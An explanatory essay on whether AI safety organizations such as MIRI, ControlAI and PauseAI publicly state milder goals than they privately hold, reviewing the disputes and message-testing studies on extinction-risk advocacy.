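# Stating milder goals than you hold: strategic moderation by AI safety organizations

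## What it means to state a milder goal than you hold

Strategic moderation means publicly asking for less than you want, or giving a milder reason for wanting it, because you expect the milder version to achieve more. Campaigners of every kind do it. It has caused an unusually bitter argument among organizations that work on the dangers of advanced AI because the gap between their public and private goals can be so wide. An organization might publicly ask for a reporting rule while privately wanting a worldwide halt to AI development.

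A group's stated aim is the goal it presents to the public, lawmakers, recruits or allies. Its held aim is the goal its leaders would name if saying it had no bad consequences for them. A group moderates when it states a milder aim than it holds because it expects the milder one to work better. A group whose held aim is just as mild as its stated aim is not moderating. The opposite of moderation is frank advocacy, which means stating the held aim and the reasons for it, even when asking for less. Outsiders can't observe a held aim directly, so they have to infer it from private remarks, old writings and leaks, and they often get it wrong.

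In AI, the disputed aims mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Many of those who rate that chance high want a pause, meaning a halt by law or treaty to the development of more powerful AI systems. For years a pause was well outside the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme, but it is now closer. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also impose a pause on advanced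 AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. It defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit that shifted from technical work towards policy and communications. MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince major powers to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. It campaigns to prevent superintelligence, chiefly by briefing legislators. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

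Two other groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, organize protests. PauseAI is a network of local organizations that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 to demand a temporary pause, and it keeps its protests legal. They were small at first, but Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported that by November 2026 hundreds of people marched in London with its British branch. Stop AI, founded in 2024, practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) reports that, according to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders set up on their own because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Stop AI belongs to the movement's radical flank, the part with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. The radical flank effect is the gain or loss that such a flank brings to the moderates. A group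 can make more extreme demands without using more extreme tactics. MIRI, for example, organizes no protests, but its demand for a worldwide shutdown goes further than PauseAI's temporary halt.

The field's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had supported AI safety since 2015 and credited its founding partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier AI while warning of its dangers. Anthropic was an early adopter of the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer publicly promises to tie further development to safety measures at set capability levels.

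### What a group can soften

The simplest way to moderate is to understate the risk. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares recalled a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The strongest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a larger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years. Soares tells the story to argue for bluntness and cannot share the details, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how common it is.

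A group can also soften the policy it wants. Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to name the extinction threat and ask for enforceable rules. If the drafters privately wanted binding limits, the bill was a softened version of their policy. But legislators weakened the bill after the first drafts, so the final text is poor evidence of what the drafters originally wanted.

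An organization can also advocate the policy it wants but give a different reason for it. In *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of hiding a wish to stop AI progress. One commenter, who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, replied with the example of advocates who argue for regulating frontier AI because it could help someone build a bioweapon. The commenter guessed that most of them believe in that danger but fear an AI takeover more, and lead with bioweapons because the argument is easier to defend. A proxy issue is a problem that a group campaigns on mainly because action on it would serve a different, unstated aim. On this account, bioweapons are only partly a proxy, since the advocates would want protection from them anyway.

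A group can also leave out the later steps of its plan. ControlAI starts by asking lawmakers to recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security. Andrea says the next steps should be national laws that prohibit developing superintelligence, then international agreements modeled on nuclear non-proliferation and backed by inspections and sanctions. ControlAI publishes the whole plan, but a group with the same plan that showed lawmakers only the first request would be understating its goal.

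Finally, an organization may not disclose its ties to funders or to a wider ideology. When Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported ControlAI's criticism of Coefficient Giving, it disclosed in the same passage that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Readers should know this when they judge the passage. A front group goes much further than leaving out such a disclosure, because it hides who founded, funds or directs it. Ideological ties are harder to judge. Much of AI safety's money comes from effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. An advocate who never mentions the connection may be concealing it or may think it irrelevant to the bill under discussion.

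### Four things that look like moderation

Suppose someone wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because $15 can pass. A commenter put this case to Leahy and Gabe and argued that it "isn't remotely dishonest" unless the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20 elsewhere. A campaigner who says "I would rather have $20, but I am asking for $15" is making an open compromise, which means asking for a second-best measure while saying that one would prefer more. A campaigner who assures employers that the demands will stop at $15, while privately planning to seek $20, is moderating. A campaigner who never mentions $20 is also moderating if the purpose of the silence is to make the demand look smaller, whether or not the silence is dishonest.

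MIRI offers an AI example of the open compromise. On a single page, it calls for a shutdown and asks that, in the meantime, governments and companies build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures that would let them halt dangerous development later.

Wording can leave it unclear whether an organization is describing its ideal or a compromise. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had called responsible scaling policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. One commenter on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* defended the phrase, saying it did not imply that no better option existed. Another replied that it loosely suggested a pause was not worth arguing about, and the first then said only that it did not *strongly* imply this. The second commenter suggested that organizations state what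 they would ideally like alongside what they are currently pushing for, which seems right and takes only one sentence.

People who sincerely oppose a pause are not stating a milder goal than they hold, and some of them take extinction risk seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He does want to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) likewise calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Taken at face value, these statements match the goals that Amodei and OpenAI hold.

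It is harder to judge whether to take Amodei's statements at face value. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observed that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve it. This is fair, but it does little to settle whether Amodei believes what he says. A person whose interests require a belief may also hold it, and many people without a stake in Anthropic accept his published reasons. His views may also have changed. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system behaves, but that it makes sense today. Someone who compared the old position with the new one might suspect that he had long hidden his aim, when he had only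 changed his mind.

Sincere uncertainty can be mistaken for evasion. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, what risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know" and turned to measures that would help either way, such as third-party audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. One commenter on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* thought the answer poorly summarized what Matheny believed; another thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The answer was moderation if Matheny had a firm estimate and withheld it, but accurate if he had none, and the transcript doesn't show which was the case.

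Groups may also divide the labour, with some making strong demands and others mild ones. The commenter who had interviewed policy staff met one who wanted a new advocacy organization *not* to coordinate its message with the staff member's own employer, because groups with different beliefs about what a good future requires should press for different policies. Everyone in such an arrangement can state their aims truthfully and in full. It becomes moderation only when the group making the mild demand shares the other group's stronger aim and has chosen the mild demand for its effect. MIRI asserts that this is common, and that many people at the pragmatic organizations agree with MIRI in private but give "the watered-down version" in public.

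### Inside, outside, and the reasons to hold back

Inside advocacy works through people with access, such as researchers at AI companies, officials, and the think-tank staff who brief them. Outside advocacy uses protests, petitions and the press to build public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits the inside route with safety provisions in the European Union's AI Act and with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Outside advocacy can reach people experts never meet, but its organizers have less control over what supporters say and do.

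Organizations that work inside government circles can still speak frankly. ControlAI, for example, talks about extinction in parliamentary offices. But insiders have more to lose by speaking plainly than outsiders do. Access is the first reason to moderate, because an official who finds a visitor alarming need not invite the visitor back. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant named OliviaJ recalled once having a rant much like Leahy and Gabe's, but growing more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. OliviaJ still thought that when people left their beliefs unstated, they made it harder for everyone else to be honest.

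Funding may also push groups to state milder goals, because where one funder dominates a field, a group has reason to avoid positions it thinks that funder dislikes. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote that grassroots organizations have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such an organization and was appealing for donations, and the shortfall alone is not evidence of why donors held back. But a new group can see from it that other AI safety work has found backers more easily.

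Protecting credibility is another reason to state a milder goal. Several people told MIRI's communications manager to stay well within the Overton window and avoid risking status by being weird. Policy staff in Washington also worry that one group can damage the credibility of others, which they call "poisoning the well". For example, newcomers might pitch a licensing scheme to congressional aides, who laugh at them for getting basic facts about Congress wrong. When an established think tank proposes a similar scheme six months later, the aides already associate it with fools. The commenter who described this thought the effect was real, and also thought it gave established groups a motive to quiet others. MIRI declined the advice its communications manager received. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* lists the rules its staff follow instead, including avoiding euphemism and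 speaking up even when that makes them seem less respectable.

Fear of ridicule is a more personal motive than concern for credibility. One of the London marchers, who gave Anadolu only his first name, said he knew his worry sounded crazy and like science fiction. When social pressure leads people to misstate their private views in public, it is called preference falsification. Moderation differs because it comes from a judgement about what will persuade, though an organization with embarrassed staff may do both and describe both as strategy.

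The remaining motive, specific to dangerous technologies, is the worry that telling the world how powerful AI could become might make companies and governments want it sooner. This was long the prevailing view at MIRI. Its staff changed course once they judged that AI had already drawn so much money and attention that silence no longer protected anyone.

### How the effects spread

The choice of message first affects the lawmakers and voters who hear it. A milder version may or may not persuade them, but either way they take from it some idea of how worried the experts are. Over time, the message may also change which policies politicians feel safe supporting, and a radical group can make the moderates look reasonable or discredit them by association. Opponents have every reason to search for a larger aim behind a small demand, and if they find one in a leaked memo or an old blog post, people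 may trust the group's later assurances less. Recruits who joined for the stated aim become the staff who decide what the organization does next, and allies may learn that they have been working towards a goal they didn't sign up for. Other groups with the same unstated goal hear nobody voice it, conclude that they are alone and soften their own message too. Eventually a senator can no longer find out what people in the field believe by reading what they publish.

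## Whether AI safety organizations say less than they believe

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety field of hiding what it wanted. Gabe is Gabriel Alfour, who later designed ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers. The two had discussed pauses with safety researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians, and said that too many of them reasoned in the same four steps:

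1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental work) stopped, but that is infeasible.
2. So I will argue for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I voice a belief or back a policy that sounds too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible one.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

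An AI safety organization that wants a halt to AI development but campaigns for something smaller can still be compromising openly. It starts to conceal its view when it thinks that admitting it would damage its credibility.

### The quarrel over scaling policies

Leahy and Gabe's newest example was the responsible scaling policy. They claimed that many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped. ARC Evals called the policies a "pragmatic middle ground", which put a moratorium at one end of a scale. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. This made their own lobbying harder, because people they spoke to replied that they were a minority even within AI safety and that most of the field saw an acceptable way to keep building larger models.

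Their evidence was their own private conversations, none of which they quoted. They did single out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the policies, as "the loudest silence" on stopping.

Christiano answered in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. He had also written a short post on scaling policies, regulation and pauses the week before. His reply answers the charge of silence well but the complaint about emphasis less well, because a person can state a belief in a blog post and still leave a different impression by promoting something else far more often.

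Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, disputed the premise that people who think the risk is high must want a halt. Greenblatt disclosed having friends in many of the groups being criticized, and gave some rough numbers with a warning that they were "not well considered".

| Scenario | Greenblatt's estimated chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Overall, with no policy assumed | 35% |
| A US executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% |
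| A 2024 law creates a good regulator that requires something like scaling policies, plus safety arguments | 5% |
| Countries jointly pause all AI progress for ten years or more, starting with chip production | 3% |

The figures are lower partly because a world that agreed to a ten-year pause would probably be handling other things well too. Even so, a person with these beliefs puts the risk far above 10%, which fits Leahy and Gabe's description, and would sincerely choose strong regulation over a pause on scaling alone. The difference between 5% and 3% is too small to mean much in numbers this rough.

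But Greenblatt's comments also partly support the accusation. The pause he thought sufficient was closer to asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make advanced AI chips, to mostly shut down. That is far more radical than anything in a scaling policy. He explained that people rarely say such things because working out which pause would beat good regulation is a hard technical problem. He later agreed that organizations should state their ideal policies, and that withholding true statements to stay respectable and gain power is "sketchy".

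Another commenter doubted that scaling policies would ever make a company stop, since the company could always argue that pausing alone does no good. This disagreement probably explains some of the anger, because an intelligent person who endorses regulated scaling looks insincere to someone who is sure it can't work.

Other replies separated candour about risk from candour about policy. One commenter noted that Amodei had publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe and that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing extinction risk a global priority. The same commenter opposed a generic government pause on its merits, and so was not hiding support for one. Another said they would gladly press a magic button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but saw no great need for everyone to announce such things. Leahy and Gabe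 could count that reply in their favour, although someone could want to press the button and still oppose any pause that real governments could run, because the button removes every problem of enforcement.

### What SB 1047 left out

In the comments on his essay for MIRI, Soares wrote that SB 1047 made at most "the faintest of allusions" to the threat of extinction. He guessed that its authors would have written a very different bill if they had believed the whole world knew how reckless the race to superintelligence was.

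The only account of the drafters' side is Soares's report of the views of an unnamed friend who helped write the bill. The friend took the veto as evidence against Soares's advice, reasoning that the bill was slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it. Soares drew the opposite lesson from how politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned that it would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would entrench the existing companies. Soares thought they had seen an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and that this was a natural conclusion when the bill asked for little more than annual reports. He conceded that either view could explain the episode, so it could not settle which was right.

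By 2025 the friend's view had shifted a little. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, were collecting endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the friend said these were "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of the Overton window. The friend was still unsure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, since an approach that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

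According to Soares, the friend never claimed that the bill expressed everything its drafters feared. The two argued about whether more candour would have helped, which suggests they agreed that the drafters had limited the text to what could pass. This doesn't show that the drafters had a hidden aim. Soares allows that the wording may simply reflect the wishes of Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill and also wanted to address harms smaller than extinction.

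One commenter said that acquaintances who had worked on the bill were quite willing to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares found even that wording evasive, because "risks" suggests remote possibilities. By that standard, almost any cautious phrasing would count as concealment. He also replied, more persuasively, that saying something in conversation is different from putting it in the draft.

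### Campaigns on other harms

ControlAI is now one of the frankest groups in the field. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by ControlAI's founder and head Andrea Miotti with Amadori and Alfour, calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. The group now campaigns only on extinction risk, but Alfour wrote in 2026 that it had begun with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". These dealt with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices). The group turned to a sustained campaign on superintelligence after raising money for one.

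Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it exaggerated the problem and relied on cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that it was in bad faith. He said he would be surprised if Alfour really thought deepfakes were so bad, and he supposed that the campaign's main purpose was to slow AI down. He argued that if there were no extinction risk, the costs of substantially regulating AI to prevent deepfakes would clearly exceed the benefits.

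Alfour replied that the harms were real. Deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, and people use them to make pornography of others without their consent, which most people find abhorrent whatever they think about the risk of extinction. One photo or ten seconds of audio is enough to imitate someone. He asked which parts of the campaign had overstated the danger, and pointed out that Habryka had never sent him the argument about costs and benefits. Earlier in the discussion, he had told another critic that his own 2026 essay argued against more campaigns of this kind.

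The reply shows that ControlAI had good reasons to care about deepfakes, but not why it chose them over other harms, which is what Habryka was guessing at. Alfour's remark about funding suggests one motive, though it may mean only that donors would fund short projects but not yet a long campaign on extinction. Deepfakes were probably at least partly a proxy. However, this is inferred from the group's priorities before and after, and nobody has produced a plan or memo from the time.

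A commenter had also accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti answered with a dated list of public statements, including a 2023 article in *TIME*, Leahy's address to the House of Lords on extinction in September 2023, two long publications in October 2024, and testimony to Canadian parliamentary committees in 2025 and 2026. The list has a gap between October 2023 and October 2024, but Miotti offered only a selection. It is convincing evidence that the group did not hide its fear of extinction, though someone who first encountered ControlAI through a web page about deepfakes would not have learned of that fear there.

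PauseAI is a clearer case of the same practice because a participant has explained the reasoning. A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI's global organization said they had believed that people could join for any reason and would come to care about extinction later, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to share the moral objection. The group ran media campaigns about copyright and got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI. The artists didn't respond, and the commenter came to think that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. PauseAI sincerely supported a pause and was open about wanting one throughout, but it gave these artists a reason other than extinction.

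### The 2026 argument over Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

In 2026 three people who know the field well argued about whether its funders and leading companies were candid. Rob Bensinger, who has worked on MIRI's communications, began it on X. He wrote that effective altruists had brought into AI safety a habit of calculating how to spin their statements. He attributed three attitudes to Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning people close to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving:

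- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist should refuse to speculate about new dangers and worry only about those the data already show, which also helps to preserve credibility.
- Skeptics must prove that technical safety methods will fail, while anyone who hopes for international coordination must prove that it can succeed.
- Worried people should jointly play down their fears, so that they gain allies and influence to use later.

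Bensinger quoted nobody in support, and he cautioned that he was relying on public statements, which might not match what these people thought.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, replied with quotations. Holden Karnofsky, who formerly led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had published a 50% estimate of doom and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and had wished for five to ten more years before AGI. He blamed the lack of time on foreign adversaries building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the matter would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he was confident that they could work it out. In Alexander's view, both men had said that AI was very dangerous and that slowing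 down would be good if possible. He thought they didn't believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, and so hadn't said it.

Alexander granted that Open Philanthropy was careful in its public wording, and he thought MIRI could have used more of that care. In its early years, MIRI had introduced DeepMind to funders and excited Silicon Valley about superintelligence, and investors had heard the promise of power more clearly than the warning.

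Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought both men were confused about who believed what. He named five people who had worked on the danger of misaligned AI at Open Philanthropy in 2022, including Karnofsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and said Bensinger's description fitted none of them. He linked to their writings as evidence that they had worried about superintelligence for years and had tried to think it through in detail. He said he had never felt pressure from them to play down his own concerns. When they discussed whether MIRI should have more influence, he said, the main objection was that MIRI was wrong about the risk and argued badly, not that it was frank about high risk.

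Shlegeris thought Anthropic's leaders did have this attitude to speculation, and that the charge about burdens of proof was fairly reasonable against them. But he didn't accuse them of hiding anything. He thought Amodei sincerely put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, an estimate Shlegeris considered badly mistaken, while the Open Philanthropy researchers generally put it higher.

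Amodei's 25% and the figure below 5% can both be accurate, because the larger number covers more kinds of disaster. Alexander agreed that Amodei did not find an AI takeover very plausible, but thought Amodei saw a high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. ControlAI had confused these quantities in a banner on X, which said that Amodei put the chance of human extinction at one in four. He had described a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. Readers who believe he gave a 25% chance of extinction will find much of his writing evasive, but he may have a different disaster in mind.

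Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" raises the same question. Alexander praised a passage saying that it would be absurd to shrug off the danger and that humanity needs to wake up, but he thought other parts of the essay clashed oddly with that alarm. If Amodei expects vastly superhuman AI within a few years, as Bensinger supposed, the calmer parts understate what he expects. Shlegeris rejected that premise. He said Amodei doubts both that intelligence far above the human level brings large further gains and that superintelligence could double manufacturing capacity every year, in which case the essay is mild because Amodei expects less.

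Alexander suggested that Amodei was also signalling that he was not one of the MIRI people, to reach readers whom MIRI had put off. Alexander meant this as a defence, but it implies that Amodei adjusts his tone for effect. Shlegeris doubted that MIRI had much to do with Amodei's tone, since most of his audience has never heard of MIRI. Amodei may well choose his tone strategically while giving his sincere estimates.

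Anthropic's statement of June 2026 raised a similar dispute about wording. Futurism quoted the company as saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI ...". News outlets around the world reported this as a call for a pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected them and described the language as "deliberately vague". The correction was right, but the statement was fairly precise about conditions. Anthropic said that several leading developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and admitted that companies can hide training runs more easily than states can hide missile silos. The quoted wording leaves open whether Anthropic wanted anyone to use the option yet. Wording alone can't show whether the company left this open deliberately, and a company whose leaders disagree may produce the same sentence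 as one hiding its view.

Another commenter objected that Shlegeris had defended the wrong people, since almost none of his examples still worked at Coefficient Giving. The commenter thought Bensinger's description, though exaggerated, was reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leadership and probably for the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shlegeris replied that these leaders held different beliefs and that the description fitted none of them especially well.

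Bensinger apologized for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general. He called his phrase about Amodei and the cluster needlessly confusing and sloppy, but kept much of his criticism of the wider culture. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates. By the end, the case that Open Philanthropy's AI researchers had concealed their fears looked weak, and the case against Anthropic's leaders had mostly become a complaint that they were wrong.

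### What could reveal a held aim

Private documents are usually the best evidence, because people write them for colleagues who already know the aim. Nobody in these disputes produced one. The commenter who defended Bensinger recalled that Cotra had once held views closer to the ones Bensinger described, including the idea of playing down concerns. Shlegeris asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's writings, and the closest match it found was a set of caveats, such as a request that people not share a draft report widely. That is weak evidence, since researchers often want to limit the spread of a draft. The commenter still remembered a strong impression from the time, but was only about 75% confident that the remarks had been written up and not just made in conversation or in private files. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out such a strategy, because people can agree on one in conversation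 without writing it down.

Testimony from people with inside knowledge is more useful. Shlegeris talks regularly with the Open Philanthropy researchers, and he suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours discussing these matters with them. Bensinger said that his view was not mainly based on first-hand conversations. Shlegeris is therefore the better source on this point, though he is also sympathetic to the researchers.

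Admissions about one's own conduct deserve more weight, because the speaker has something to lose by making them. Besides Alfour and the former PauseAI organizer, several commenters on Soares's essay made such admissions. One had been more cautious about sharing their views than they now wished, partly because of the prevailing advice. Another admitted to sometimes telling outsiders that stopping AI development was naive while privately wishing it would stop. A third, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, described heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". People who comment on an essay praising courage are not a representative sample of the field. But their accounts make it hard to deny that there was a gap between private beliefs and public statements around 2023, and they suggest that social pressure caused some of it.

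Outsiders can also find gaps between what people say and what they believe by comparing their public statements to different audiences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator later asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman let that milder reading stand and talked about employment. But he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he was not keeping the belief secret. And because he runs an AI company, his conduct is weak evidence about advocacy groups.

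An anonymous survey could measure how common the gap is by asking staff at AI policy groups which policy they would choose if they could say so without consequences, and which one they last recommended to an official. None of the participants cited such a survey. The nearest substitute is the guess about bioweapons and takeover by the commenter who had interviewed policy staff. The commenter also suspected that many would understate the takeover risk if asked directly, but had no specific evidence and didn't count how many people had said what. Without a count, nobody can tell whether the practice is common across the field or confined to a few groups.

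## Which version persuades the public and lawmakers

Whether a milder message persuades more people depends on what an organization needs from them. One voter may come to believe that AI could cause extinction and still oppose a ban. Another may want strict safety rules because they worry about jobs or children, without thinking about extinction. Either may never sign a petition or write to a representative. Researchers therefore have to measure belief, policy support and action separately, because a message that does well on one can do badly on another.

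### What gets people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, wanted to know why so many people worry about AI but so few campaign about it. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding appeal on Manifund, proposes telling randomly assigned groups about different harms from AI, then recording what people say they will do and whether they sign a petition or join a campaign. The researchers registered their plan for the British trial in advance and reported results from 3,467 adults in March 2026. Of the harms tested, extinction scored lowest on an index of willingness to act.

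| Harm from AI (four of those tested) | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scores exactly 100, so the scores are best read as comparisons between harms, not as percentages of people. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but this overall figure doesn't show how many signed because of extinction.

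The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research. The network inferred that warfare was the issue most likely to set off protests, but environmental damage ranked first on the index of action. Campaigners who base their message on polls about worry may therefore choose an issue that is less likely to move people to act.

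Extinction also came last in an American survey. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them score everything highly. Jobs came first on average, and children also did very well. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

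Respondents in this survey only had to choose between sentences. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message that usually loses to one about jobs might still persuade people who saw it alone. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly worded one could pull down the average. This happened to the mental health theme, whose score rose to about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Bad wording may also have hurt the extinction messages, but this is less likely because Social Change Lab got the same ranking in another country with another method.

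Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. It also discusses a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion by showing a nuclear war. The team responds that Hiroshima was familiar to everyone and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, extinction from AI could become a stronger theme after an incident that people can picture.

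They advise campaigning on harms people already care about and steering the resulting pressure towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that it could also lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence. A group that followed this advice without mentioning its interest in extinction would be using children's safety at least partly as a proxy issue.

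A concrete topic doesn't guarantee action either. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed people competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, then invited them to sign petitions on Change.org. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to engage with the petitions and lowered support for the more extreme ones. The team thinks this helps explain why politicians hesitate to make AI a bigger issue.

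This complicates the case for leading with jobs. Messages about jobs did best in the American message test, but the narratives that reduced petition signing were about AI's economic effects. The two results are compatible if people find the subject compelling but recoil when someone presents it as a political fight. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. The petition experiment didn't include messages about extinction, so it can't show whether those would have done better.

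### What people come to believe

Warning about extinction looks more promising when the aim is to change beliefs and the audience has time to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose essay on courage argues for this kind of bluntness, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

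Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 didn't change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and this was a move from one range to the next.

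The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten is too few to say much about experts, but if a message persuades newcomers and not experts, it may be because newcomers don't yet know enough to evaluate it.

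The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from the social pressure of answering straight after a persuasive talk. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience was unusual too, since it had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. It began at 50%, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used almost the same question found a median estimate of 5%. The study does suggest that a blunt case needn't drive away an interested audience when the speaker has an hour and a moderator pushes back. It didn't measure which policies people wanted or whether they did anything afterwards.

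In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. They were testing a worry among some campaigners that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing.

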